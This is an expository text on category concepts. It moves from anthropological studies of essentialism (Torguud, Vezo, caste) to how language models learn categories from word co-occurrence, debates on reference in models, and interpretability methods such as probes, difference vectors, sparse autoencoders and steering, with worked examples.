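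Caste in India should be a good test, because people belong to a caste by descent and are supposed to marry within it. Gelman cites a 1998 study in which Ramaswami Mahalingam asked Indian adults about babies switched at birth. Upper-caste adults expected the babies to keep the nature of the caste they were born into, but lower-caste adults did not. Both groups must know the marriage rules, so the rules alone don't produce the belief. Gil-White suggests that lower-caste people now have a political reason to deny that caste is innate, and predicts that those in cities will deny it more than those in villages. If he is right, people's answers about adopted babies, including the Torguud answers, depend partly on what they would like to be true.

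### People who learn to be what they are

The Vezo, who fish along the west coast of Madagascar, say that a person becomes Vezo by living as one and learning to swim, sail and fish. People who move inland and take up farming can become Masikoro, the name for the farmers there. Astuti, Gregg Solomon and Susan Carey tested this in *Constraints on Conceptual Development* (2004), using adoption stories much like Gil-White's. Vezo adults generally said that a child born to one group and raised by the other would belong to the group that raised it.

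The same adults understood inheritance well enough to say that the child's body would resemble that of its birth parents, but they didn't think that being Vezo depended on the body. Vezo children were more inclined than adults to think that birth decides which group a person belongs to. Perhaps children begin with a belief in inborn kinds of people, and Vezo adults have learned better. Or the children may have found it easier to think about bodies and parents than about what makes someone Vezo, and so applied what they knew about inheriting a body to belonging to a group.

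Gil-White says that the Vezo would be a real counterexample only if they had descent-based membership and a rule of marrying within the group. That is fair, given how he states his prediction, but it reveals a problem with the adoption stories. If researchers decide whether a group has descent-based membership by asking whose child the baby is, they are using the same answer as both the condition for essentialism and the first sign of it. Only the further question, about how the child will behave, is a separate test of essentialism.

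Actual adoptions don't always turn out as Torguuds might predict. In *How Russians Become Buryats*, Galindabaeva and Karbainov (2025) studied Russian children adopted by families of Buryats, a Mongol people in Russia. The children look strikingly different from their new families, but over time they began to speak Buryat and follow Buddhist or shamanist rituals, and came to think of themselves as Buryat or as both Buryat and Russian. Galindabaeva and Karbainov attribute much of this to upbringing in the family. The children's neighbours may still see them differently from how they see themselves, as with the boy in Gil-White's third question, who also thought he was a Mongol.

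The anthropologist Tamara Hale found a different departure from essentialism in Yapatera, a village in northern Peru where many people have both African and indigenous ancestors. Villagers use words for race to describe how someone looks, but not to predict what that person will be like. They can see that children get their colouring from their parents, yet they don't treat race as a sign of anything deeper. Descent alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people think of a category as a natural kind.

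### Informative without being natural

Conversely, people can learn a lot from a category without thinking it natural. If you hear that someone is a judge, you can guess her education, income, working hours and what she wears to work, though none of these come from an essence that judges share. Gil-White notes that someone can likewise rely on a stereotype of a group without believing that the group has an essence.

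Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst (2000), in *Essentialist beliefs about social categories*, asked American students to rate a wide range of social categories on several beliefs that psychologists usually count as essentialist. The ratings fell along two dimensions, and a category could be high on one and low on the other. The first was how natural a category seemed, including whether its boundaries seemed sharp and its membership fixed. The second was how much its members seemed to have in common and how much you could learn about someone from knowing they belonged to it.

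In *Generics designate kinds but not always essences* (2019), Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil report experiments that found the same separation. They told adults about unfamiliar categories, using general statements of the form "members of this group do such-and-such". Earlier researchers had thought that such statements lead people to believe in an essence. Noyes and Keil asked separately whether people thought the category was a real kind, whose members have many things in common, and whether something inborn was responsible. The general statements mainly affected the first belief. They increased belief in an essence only when the properties were biological. When the properties were cultural, people concluded that the category was a real kind but explained it some other way.

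Generalising from one member of a social group to another is weaker evidence of essentialism than is usually assumed. When Gelman and Markman's children generalised from one fish to another, essentialists inferred that the children believed in a hidden cause. But an adult who generalises as readily from one judge to another shows only that she finds the category informative. To find out whether she thinks it is natural, a researcher has to ask her what would happen to a member who grew up somewhere else or lost every outward sign of membership.

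Whether people see a collection of individuals as a group is a separate question from whether they treat it as a natural kind. David Hamilton and colleagues, in their comment on Gil-White, describe research in which people rated families and committees as more tightly knit groups than social categories such as women or Jews. But people are more comfortable generalising about these larger, looser categories than about the members of a particular family. The Mongolian clans fit this pattern. Nearly all the Bangyakhan are related, they know one another, and they migrate together, yet nobody expected a Bangyakhan baby raised among strangers to grow up with Bangyakhan ways.

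The psychologists Myron Rothbart and Marjorie Taylor thought that people come to believe a group has an essence when they think nobody can leave it and expect its members to be alike. In their view, both beliefs depend on circumstances, so belief in the essence can change too. If two clans fought a long and bitter war over grazing land, for example, their members might start to see one another as different by nature, even if the rules about marriage and descent stayed the same.

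## How language models learn categories from text

A Fang child learns who counts as a healer partly by watching healers at work and partly from stories about them. A language model trained on text has only the stories to learn from, but it can still learn categories by predicting the next token, because words for similar things tend to appear in similar sentences.

### From prediction to similar vectors

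Suppose the training text includes "the robin flew back to its nest" and "the sparrow flew back to its nest". The model should give "nest" a high probability in both sentences. It computes its prediction from the vectors of the preceding words, so if "robin" and "sparrow" have similar vectors, what it learns about one also improves its predictions about the other. Training adjusts the vectors to improve predictions, so over many sentences it tends to make these two more alike.

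Words that appear in similar contexts also develop similar unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. Either "robin" or "sparrow" could follow "singing in the hedge was a small brown". The model needs to give the two words similar scores in many contexts like this one, and the simplest way to do that is with similar unembedding vectors. The vectors don't become identical, because "robin" is much more likely than "sparrow" in a sentence about Christmas cards.

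Similarities between words help a model most when a word is rare. Few people write about the dunnock, a small brown bird, but a handful of sentences about dunnocks in hedges may be enough to bring the word's vector close to the vectors for other small birds. The model can then predict that a dunnock lays eggs, even if its training text never mentioned dunnock eggs.

### A worked example

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

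$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i\,P_j}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of the two words separately. PMI is zero when the words appear together as often as they would by chance, positive when they appear together more often, and negative when less often.

The invented numbers below show how many of every 10,000 words near "robin" are "fly", how many are "nest", and so on. The last row gives the rate near words in general. The PMI is in brackets, in base-2 logarithms, so each extra point means a doubling. For example, "fly" is four times as common near "robin" as in general (32 against 8), so its PMI is 2.

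| | fly | nest | swim | river | eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 32 (2) | 32 (3) | 2 (−1) | 8 (0) | 32 (2) |
| sparrow | 64 (3) | 16 (2) | 2 (−1) | 8 (0) | 32 (2) |
| trout | 8 (0) | 2 (−1) | 16 (2) | 64 (3) | 32 (2) |
| salmon | 4 (−1) | 4 (0) | 32 (3) | 32 (2) | 32 (2) |
| hammer | 2 (−2) | 2 (−1) | 1 (−2) | 4 (−1) | 1 (−3) |
| words in general | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The dot product of two words' PMI values measures how similar the words are. Robin and sparrow score 17, and trout and salmon score 16. Each bird scores between −2 and 0 with each fish, and hammer scores −11 or −12 with each of the four animals. The birds therefore form one cluster and the fish another, although the table has no entry for "bird" or "fish". "Eat" is the only column in which all four animals are above zero, and it separates them from hammer more than any other column does. In a real table, many other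 columns, such as "wild" and "species", would also help group them as animals.

These clusters resemble the family resemblances that Rosch and Mervis measured, but they are based on neighbouring words instead of attributes. No single neighbouring word has to determine which cluster a word belongs to. For example, "trout" appears near "fly" at the average rate because of fly-fishing, but it is still grouped with "salmon". Text also partly determines which features matter. Hardly anyone writes that a sparrow weighs less than a piano, so that fact barely affects the counts.

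Word2vec, a program released in 2013, learns one vector per word by predicting which words appear nearby. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that this amounts to compressing a table of PMI values. The dot product of a word's vector with a neighbour's vector approximates the two words' PMI minus a constant. Each vector has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has words, so the program can't store every entry separately. It approximates the table best by capturing columns that rise and fall together, as "fly" and "nest" do in this table. Language models also use word order and much longer passages, so a table like this explains only part of what they learn.

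### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend this explanation from clusters to whole taxonomies. They start from how often the category words appear near one another, rather than from shared neighbours as in the worked example. "Tree", for example, appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". They use WordNet, a database that links nouns to more general nouns, as the correct taxonomy. In their example, "tree" and "flower" are two links apart, through "plant", while "tree" and "bird" are four links apart, through "organism".

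Their measure of co-occurrence is a close relative of PMI:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

This measure ranks pairs of words in the same order as PMI but stays between −2 and 2. In English Wikipedia, its average falls as words get further apart in the taxonomy. On the curve Nava and Wyart fitted, each extra link between two words reduces the average to about 29% of its previous value.

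The theory assumes that $M$ depends only on this distance. This assumption determines how the word vectors must be arranged. A simplified case with four words and invented values shows why a hierarchy appears.

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| tree | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| bird | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| fish | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

If we give the two plants +1 and the two animals −1, we can take the dot product of each row with these four numbers. The flower and tree rows each give 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2, and the bird and fish rows each give −1.2. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 1.2. A pattern that is simply multiplied by a number in this way is called an eigenvector, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. The pattern with +1 for flower, −1 for tree and 0 for the animals is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.6, as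 is the matching pattern for bird and fish. The pattern with +1 for all four words has eigenvalue 1.6.

Word2vec builds its vectors approximately from these patterns, starting with the one with the largest multiplier. The first pattern is common to all the words, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two make the finer distinctions. If pairs of words in the same branch have the value $a$ and pairs in different branches have $b$, the multipliers are $1 + a - 2b$ for the broad split and $1 - a$ for the finer ones. The broad split therefore comes first whenever $a$ is greater than $b$, meaning that "flower" appears near "tree" more often than near "bird". Nava and Wyart prove that the main splits come in the same order in larger regular trees, provided $M$ is positive and falls with distance. Vectors therefore need more numbers to hold fine categories than broad ones.

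To test the theory, Nava and Wyart took 11,735 nouns, each matched to a single WordNet sense. They sampled sets of 15 that form a regular tree, with one word at the top, two beneath it, four beneath those and eight at the bottom. They then compared the main directions in the actual vectors with the predicted ones, and repeated the comparison with the words shuffled. The real arrangement matched the prediction much better than the shuffled ones, both in vectors computed from Wikipedia counts and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Only 21 words could head a tree of 15, but 144 could head a tree of seven, and the match was still better than chance for most of them.

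The Wikipedia vectors came from the same counts that Nava and Wyart used to fit their curve, so that test mainly checks whether an average trend holds in small groups of words. The Gemma result is more impressive because nobody had fitted Gemma's vectors to the theory. But the match was much weaker in activations from the middle layers of Gemma and of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Nava and Wyart gave the models single words with no sentence around them and didn't search for the best layer, so other activations might match better. So far, the theory explains the fixed vectors for words much better than the activations the models compute from them.

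It also offers a simpler explanation of an earlier finding. Kiho Park and colleagues had found that the difference between a model's vector for a category, such as "animal", and its vector for a subcategory, such as "bird", is roughly at right angles to the category's vector. They suggested that this lets the model change a representation from bird to fish without making it any less an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors they had built from their fitted curve alone. The right angles may still be useful to a model, but they aren't evidence that it has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

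The theory leaves out words with several common meanings, such as "bat", and it fits irregular taxonomies only approximately. It also hasn't been extended to the way language models train. Gemma's vectors might have this arrangement for some other reason. A more direct test would be to train models on text altered to change which words appear together. The theory also doesn't explain why "tree" appears near "plant". Presumably people write about trees and plants together because they already think of trees as plants, in which case the model recovers a hierarchy that the writers had.

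### Sentences about categories

Language models can learn that a robin is a kind of bird from sentences that say so, or from phrases like "robins and other birds". To predict the last word of that phrase, a model has to learn which general terms apply to robins. Counts of nearby words don't show which word names the broader category, since "robin" appears near both "bird" and "worm". Sentences that name the category can also counteract misleading contexts. "Whale" appears near "sea" and "swim", much as "shark" does, but many writers also call whales mammals.

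Text also contains generic statements, which describe a category without specifying how many of its members fit the description. "Tigers have stripes" is true despite the occasional albino, and "ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't. Like a prototype, these statements describe what to expect of a category and leave room for exceptions. A model that has learned that birds lay eggs and that a dunnock is a bird has another way to predict that dunnocks lay eggs.

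People also write about supposed hidden natures. They may write that a girl raised by Kazakhs is still a Mongol inside, or that a healer is a fraud despite his successes. A model can learn what people tend to say next in such cases, whether or not the hidden nature exists. It could therefore reproduce essentialist judgments about people without any independent evidence for them.

Explicit definitions probably matter less for everyday words. A dictionary defines "weed" in a sentence or two, but gardeners use the word constantly, and every token in the training text counts towards the penalty. The model is therefore likely to learn most of what it knows about "weed" from ordinary use. Definitions could matter more for a term like "prime number". The words near "91" do little to show that it equals 7 × 13, so a model that applied the definition would make better predictions than one that relied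 on context. Researchers could measure how much definitions and "is a" sentences contribute by removing them from the text and training a second model on the rest.

### Do the words refer to anything?

All these sources of evidence connect words to other words. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, because meaning relates that form to something outside language. If they are right, a model could group "robin" with "sparrow" even though neither word, as the model uses it, refers to a bird.

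The Twin Earth thought experiment shows how serious this objection is. On Twin Earth, the liquid people call "water" seems just like water in everyday life but isn't H2O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets could have written exactly the same sentences about "water". Models trained in the same way on the two sets of text would contain the same numbers, so the numbers alone can't make one model's "water" refer to H2O and the other's to a different liquid.

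But the same is true of what was in the speakers' heads, and their words referred anyway. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this to answer the objection. They imagine Luke, who knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from reading one sentence, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke repeats it in a text message. His claim is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's, but it is still about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't be saying anything about anyone.

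Luke has no substantial true beliefs about Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, his use of the name still refers to Peano because, unlike the ants, he belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. A model's training text also comes from that community, so the model's words might refer for the same reason. Putnam's word "elm" likewise referred to elms even though he couldn't recognise one.

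Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model's words refer to things. They say it depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers in the relevant sense. They distinguish this from whether the model itself refers to anything by using those words. They do answer the claim that learning from text alone rules out reference. They end with an imagined person, Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has learned to communicate through a text-only screen. Most people would probably accept that Izzy can talk about Peano, though the fact that Izzy has a mind may influence them.

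### What a history of use leaves open

A word's history can't fully explain what the word refers to. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, asks why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Whenever people used the word for a sample of water, oxygen was present too, so its history connects it to both. Deferring to chemists doesn't easily solve the problem, because what they count as water varies with the experiment.

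This is a good objection to the idea that history alone fixes reference, but it applies to people as much as to models. Something besides history must rule out oxygen when people say "water". A model could learn it from text if it is a pattern of use, such as saying that water is wet and that oxygen is a gas, but may lack it if it is an intention. Ostertag accepts that models could in principle refer if they had the right intentions, or if reference didn't require speakers to defer to others, but he doubts that either is true.

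Kripke thought that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Koch argues in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that a model's design can take the place of this intention. People can start using a name differently, so their intentions matter, whereas developers build a model to continue the uses in its training text. This is plausible for ordinary questions about Napoleon, but if a user tells a chatbot that Napoleon is her aardvark, it will usually use the name that way too. Its design therefore doesn't simply preserve the older use, although the chatbot could borrow the new reference from the user in this case.

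Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the meanings of many words, not just names, depend on intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. It is a cricket or baseball bat. What she said seems false, even though everyone around her would naturally take her to mean the sports equipment. What "bat" means on this occasion therefore depends at least partly on Sita. They argue that nothing in a model could play this role, because the model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is relevant.

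That is true only before the first layer. Later activations for "bat" depend on the preceding words, so the model has internal states that could distinguish the two meanings. Such a state may still not amount to an intention, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have other reasons for doubting that it does. For example, the same kind of network can process sequences of amino acids, and they argue that nothing in it indicates whether its vectors stand for proteins or for English. They accept that people can still gain knowledge from what models produce.

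Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that a chain of past uses of the word "Paris" doesn't explain how a model tells Paris in France apart from Paris in Texas. To do that, the model needs a network of associations and distinctions, which training can turn into numbers. On this view, the word's history connects it to actual cities, while its relations to other words allow the model to select the right city in context. Rhee thinks that any reference a model has is derived from human language and differs from human reference.

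In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state inside a model to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, which it can do indirectly through what people have written. Training must also have kept the state because carrying that information was useful. They think further training for factual accuracy can meet the second condition, since whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is. But if developers reward answers that match what human raters believe, training may favour information about the raters' beliefs instead.

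Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that even if a state inside a model represents something, it may not match any human concept. A state that responds to "trout", "salmon" and "cod" might represent fish or seafood. Testing it on "goldfish" and "squid" would help to tell which.

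## Methods for finding a concept inside a language model

Researchers who suspect that some state inside a model represents birds, fish or seafood first have to find it among the thousands of numbers in each activation. With most methods, they look for a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation. The dot product of the two lists measures how far the activation extends in that direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the somewhat contested idea that many concepts correspond to directions.

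The methods in this section look for one concept at a time. Other methods compare many concepts at once, such as representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by the pattern of similarities each has among a set of items. To see how the single-concept methods work, suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each: (2, 1) for "robin", (3, 1) for "sparrow", (0, 1) for "trout" and (1, 3) for "hammer".

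### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a category off a model's activations. To make one for "bird", a researcher runs the model on sentences about birds and other things, records the activation at the relevant word in one layer, and labels each activation "bird" or "not bird". The probe has a list of weights $w$, one for each number in the activation, and a constant $b$. It computes

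$$p(\text{bird} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to give the correct labels higher probabilities. The language model itself doesn't change.

With $w = (2, 0)$ and $b = -3$, the probe gives "robin" a probability of 0.73 and "sparrow" 0.95, but "trout" 0.05 and "hammer" 0.27. It classifies all four correctly using only the first number. A probe with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1.5$ also classifies all four correctly. So a probe can succeed without finding the direction the model uses for birds, if there is one.

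When a model's activations contain more numbers than the researcher has examples, a probe trained on them can nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore test probes on sentences that weren't in the training set. But if the same words appear in both sets, the probe may have memorised which words are birds.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label, so that "robin" and "hammer" might be in one group and "sparrow" and "trout" in the other. She then trains a second probe on these labels and tests it on new sentences with the same words. This probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If the bird probe is right 95% of the time and the control probe 90%, the bird probe may also have relied on memorisation. That explanation is less likely if the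 control probe is right only 55% of the time.

A control task can't show which category the probe has learned, though. If almost every bird in the training sentences flies and almost nothing else does, a probe for flying things will look like a probe for birds. Testing the probe on penguins, bats and aeroplanes would help distinguish the two.

### Difference vectors

A difference vector requires no training. It is the mean activation for members of a category minus the mean for non-members. The two birds average (2.5, 1) and the two other things average (0.5, 2), so the difference vector is

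$$v = (2.5,\ 1) - (0.5,\ 2) = (2,\ -1).$$

A researcher can classify a new activation by taking its dot product with $v$ and comparing the result with the score of the point midway between the two averages. That point is (1.5, 1.5), which scores $2 \times 1.5 - 1.5 = 1.5$. If the activation for "penguin" is (2, 2), it scores 2 and is classified as a bird. "Robin" scores 3 and "sparrow" 5, so "penguin" is the closest of the three to the boundary. A researcher would have to compare these scores with people's typicality ratings before treating them as a measure of typicality.

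Difference vectors are misleading when the two groups of sentences differ in something besides the concept. If the bird sentences are mostly about gardens and the others mostly about workshops, the vector will partly represent gardens. Using pairs of sentences that differ in only one word reduces this problem, because subtraction cancels whatever they share.

A probe can detect a concept better than a difference vector by correcting for unrelated features, but this makes its direction a worse guide to the concept. Suppose the first number in an activation is higher for sentences about birds and also rises with sentence length, while the second number depends only on length. If sentences about birds and other sentences have similar average lengths, the difference vector will be roughly (1, 0). A probe can do better with (1, −1), because subtracting the second number removes the effect of length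 from the first, but the second component of that direction has nothing to do with birds.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and difference vectors can find only concepts that a researcher has thought of and collected examples for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from activations without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each one might represent. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the usual design in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). Given an activation $h$, the autoencoder computes

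$$z = \sigma(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, but $\sigma$ sets most of its entries to zero, usually by cutting off those below a threshold. Each remaining entry is the strength of one direction, or feature, and $\hat h$ is the sum of those features in the given strengths, plus a constant. Training minimises

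$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where the first term is the error in the copy, and $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of entries in $z$ that aren't zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the autoencoder use fewer features for each activation.

Researchers then label the features, usually by giving another language model the passages on which a feature is most active and asking what the passages have in common. If the passages are about robins, herons and owls, the label will probably be "birds".

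One difficulty is feature splitting. A larger autoencoder may have no general feature for birds, only separate ones for songbirds, seabirds and poultry. The size of the autoencoder therefore partly determines how finely the model seems to divide birds. Jørgensen and Hansen look for mismatches between features and concepts by checking how often a feature is active when the concept is absent and how often it is inactive when the concept is present. A feature that is active only on birds, but not on most of them, probably represents a narrower category.

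Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the activation for "robin" is the sum of a bird direction and a robin direction. The autoencoder could copy it using one feature for each, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. But a single robin feature that points along the sum would copy it just as well with a penalty of $\lambda$. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the bird feature stays inactive on robins while still responding to herons and owls. Anyone who relied on the bird feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent robins as birds. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues reported this effect in spelling. Features that seemed to detect a word's first letter failed on particular words beginning with that letter.

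Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so failing to find a bird feature in one of them is weak evidence that the language model lacks the concept.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe may read "bird" off a model's activations even though nothing later in the model depends on that information. The activation for "robin" resembles those for other birds because people write similar things about them. When someone asks whether robins lay eggs, the model could answer from what it has learned about robins in particular, without using the category "bird".

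In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that changing a concept in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 affected some tasks involving that concept but not others. They gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. With a Spanish passage, they could read the word "Spanish" off the activations whether they asked the model to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it.

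### Changing the activations

Gurnee and colleagues could tell the tasks apart only by changing the activations. Such a change is called an intervention, and there are three common types.

The first removes a direction. To remove the difference vector $v$ from an activation, subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v.$$

For the penguin, this gives $(2, 2) - \tfrac{2}{5}(2, -1) = (1.2,\ 2.4)$, which has a dot product of zero with $v$. If the model relies on this direction to infer that penguins have feathers, removing it should make the model less likely to say that they do. Any damage to an activation might spoil the answer, so it is useful to compare this effect with that of removing a random direction, which should be smaller. If removing the direction changes nothing, the model may not need it, or it may have the same information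 elsewhere.

Researchers can also swap activations between prompts. They run the model on "The number of legs on a robin is" and "The number of legs on a beetle is", then repeat the first run with the activation for "beetle" in place of the one for "robin". If the answer changes from two to six, the answer depends on something in that activation. But the activation contains everything the model has computed about beetles by that point, so the swap doesn't show that the category "insect" matters. Researchers can test this more precisely by exchanging only the parts of the activations that lie along two chosen directions.

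The third type is adding a direction. Adding $v$ to the activation for "hammer" gives $(1, 3) + (2, -1) = (3,\ 2)$, which scores 4, well into the bird side. Researchers call this steering when they use it to change what a model writes. If the model starts mentioning birds, the vector may just be promoting the word "bird". The evidence that the model has classified the hammer as a bird would be stronger if it also said that a hammer has feathers and hatches from an egg. Large additions can also push activations far outside their usual range, and the model may then write nonsense.

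### Comparing the methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the same concepts. It used two layers in each of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 texts that contained it, and the researchers collected another 72 that didn't. The detection test also included deliberately confusing texts, in which a related word had a different meaning. For "bird", such a text might describe cranes on a building site.

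They measured detection by the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. For steering, they changed the activations while the model answered ordinary requests. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request, and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, an average that is low if any rating is low, so an answer that only repeats "bird" does badly.

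| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

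Difference vectors and probes detected concepts about equally well, but the difference vectors steered the model better. The sentence-length example suggests this may be because a probe's direction includes corrections that help detect a concept but have nothing to do with producing it.

A method that counted words scored 0.914 without using the model's activations, so most of the answers must have been predictable from the text alone. A detection score of 0.94 is therefore only slightly better than what is possible without looking inside a model.

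Sparse autoencoders did poorly at detection partly because the labels on their features were unreliable. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose a better feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

Steering improved in later experiments by Jørgensen and Hansen, who labelled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each feature in Gemma-2-9B's autoencoders, they measured how often it was active in each post and matched the feature to the tag that its activity predicted best. They kept only the 50 best matches. To steer with a feature, they set its strength to a fixed value, rebuilt the activation from the features, and added back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce.

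Steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA, which trains a model further by adjusting a small number of extra weights, scored about 0.59 there on the larger Gemma model. Prompting still worked better, though Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this comparison is a little unfair because developers train models to follow prompts.

The result changes the ranking of sparse autoencoders, but less than the scores suggest. AxBench started with a concept and looked for a feature, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that had good features. Their tags were also simpler than AxBench's labels, and prompting also scored higher on them. They didn't test difference vectors on the same tags, so the experiment doesn't show which method would do better. Anyone studying "bird" would also need that concept to be among the good matches.

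Jørgensen and Hansen also found that leaving out their test of how much each feature affects the model's output made little difference to steering. So features that they chose almost entirely for detecting a topic usually also made the model write about it. A carefully labelled feature therefore seems to be a good candidate for one that the model uses, although detecting a concept doesn't prove that the model uses it.

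### Chilling a drink with yesterday

People can chill a drink with ice or, less commonly, with snow. They can't chill it with fire, and chilling it with yesterday makes no sense. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) call these four categories probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. They looked for difference vectors between the categories in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to OLMo-2-13B.

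The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ mainly in their category, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" (inconceivable). For each pair, they subtracted one sentence's activation at the final full stop from the other's. They then averaged these differences separately for each of the six possible pairs of categories, which gave six vectors. They chose which layer's activations to use by repeatedly fitting the vector on four fifths of the sentence pairs and testing it on the rest.

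They then tested the vectors on sentences from three other datasets. To decide which of two sentences was impossible and which was probable, they compared the sentences' dot products with the relevant vector. Some of the new sentences belonged to their categories for different reasons than the original ones did. For example, the original impossible sentences broke laws of physics, whereas being born with two wings is impossible because of biology.

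Instead of looking inside the model, researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to the sentences. In models with at least two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the difference vectors distinguished every pair of categories tested at least as well as probability did, and sometimes much better. Probability was especially misleading when an inconceivable sentence contained related words. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes less sense than the same sentence with "traveler", but microscopes are more closely related to research. The vectors also worked on "The laptop bought the teacher", which has the same words as the ordinary sentence "The teacher bought the laptop". In smaller models the results were mixed, and probability was better at telling probable sentences from inconceivable ones.

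The distinctions emerged in much the same order from smaller to larger models, from earlier to later layers, and from the start to the end of training. The models first separated inconceivable sentences from the rest, then probable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. Young children also have trouble with the last distinction.

In the work described so far, researchers decided which category each sentence belonged to. Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could predict how ordinary people would split when choosing a category for a sentence. They calculated each sentence's dot products with three of the vectors, then fitted a formula that converts these three scores into the proportion of people who would choose each category. They predicted each sentence's proportions using a formula fitted without that sentence.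 The examples below come from an experiment in which people judged whether events were possible, and the scores come from Gemma-2-9B.

| Event | People who said it was possible | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
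| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

People disagreed about how to classify staying awake for five days, much as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students disagreed about bookends, and the vectors placed it between the clear cases. Across three sets of human judgments, the vectors predicted people's answers more accurately than probability did, and also better predicted which sentences people would disagree about.

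Part of the advantage over probability could come from having three scores instead of one. But the difference vectors also did better than three random directions and better than the three directions along which ordinary text varies most. Because the formula was fitted to people's answers, the experiment shows that the model's activations contain information about graded human judgments, but not that the model would give those judgments if asked.

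Lepori and colleagues also compared the vectors with people's ratings of other properties of sentences. Scores on the vector between probable and improbable closely followed how likely people thought an event was, while scores on the vector between impossible and inconceivable followed how easily people could picture what the sentence described. This suggests that people may tell nonsense from mere impossibility by trying to picture what a sentence describes, though nobody has tested this directly.

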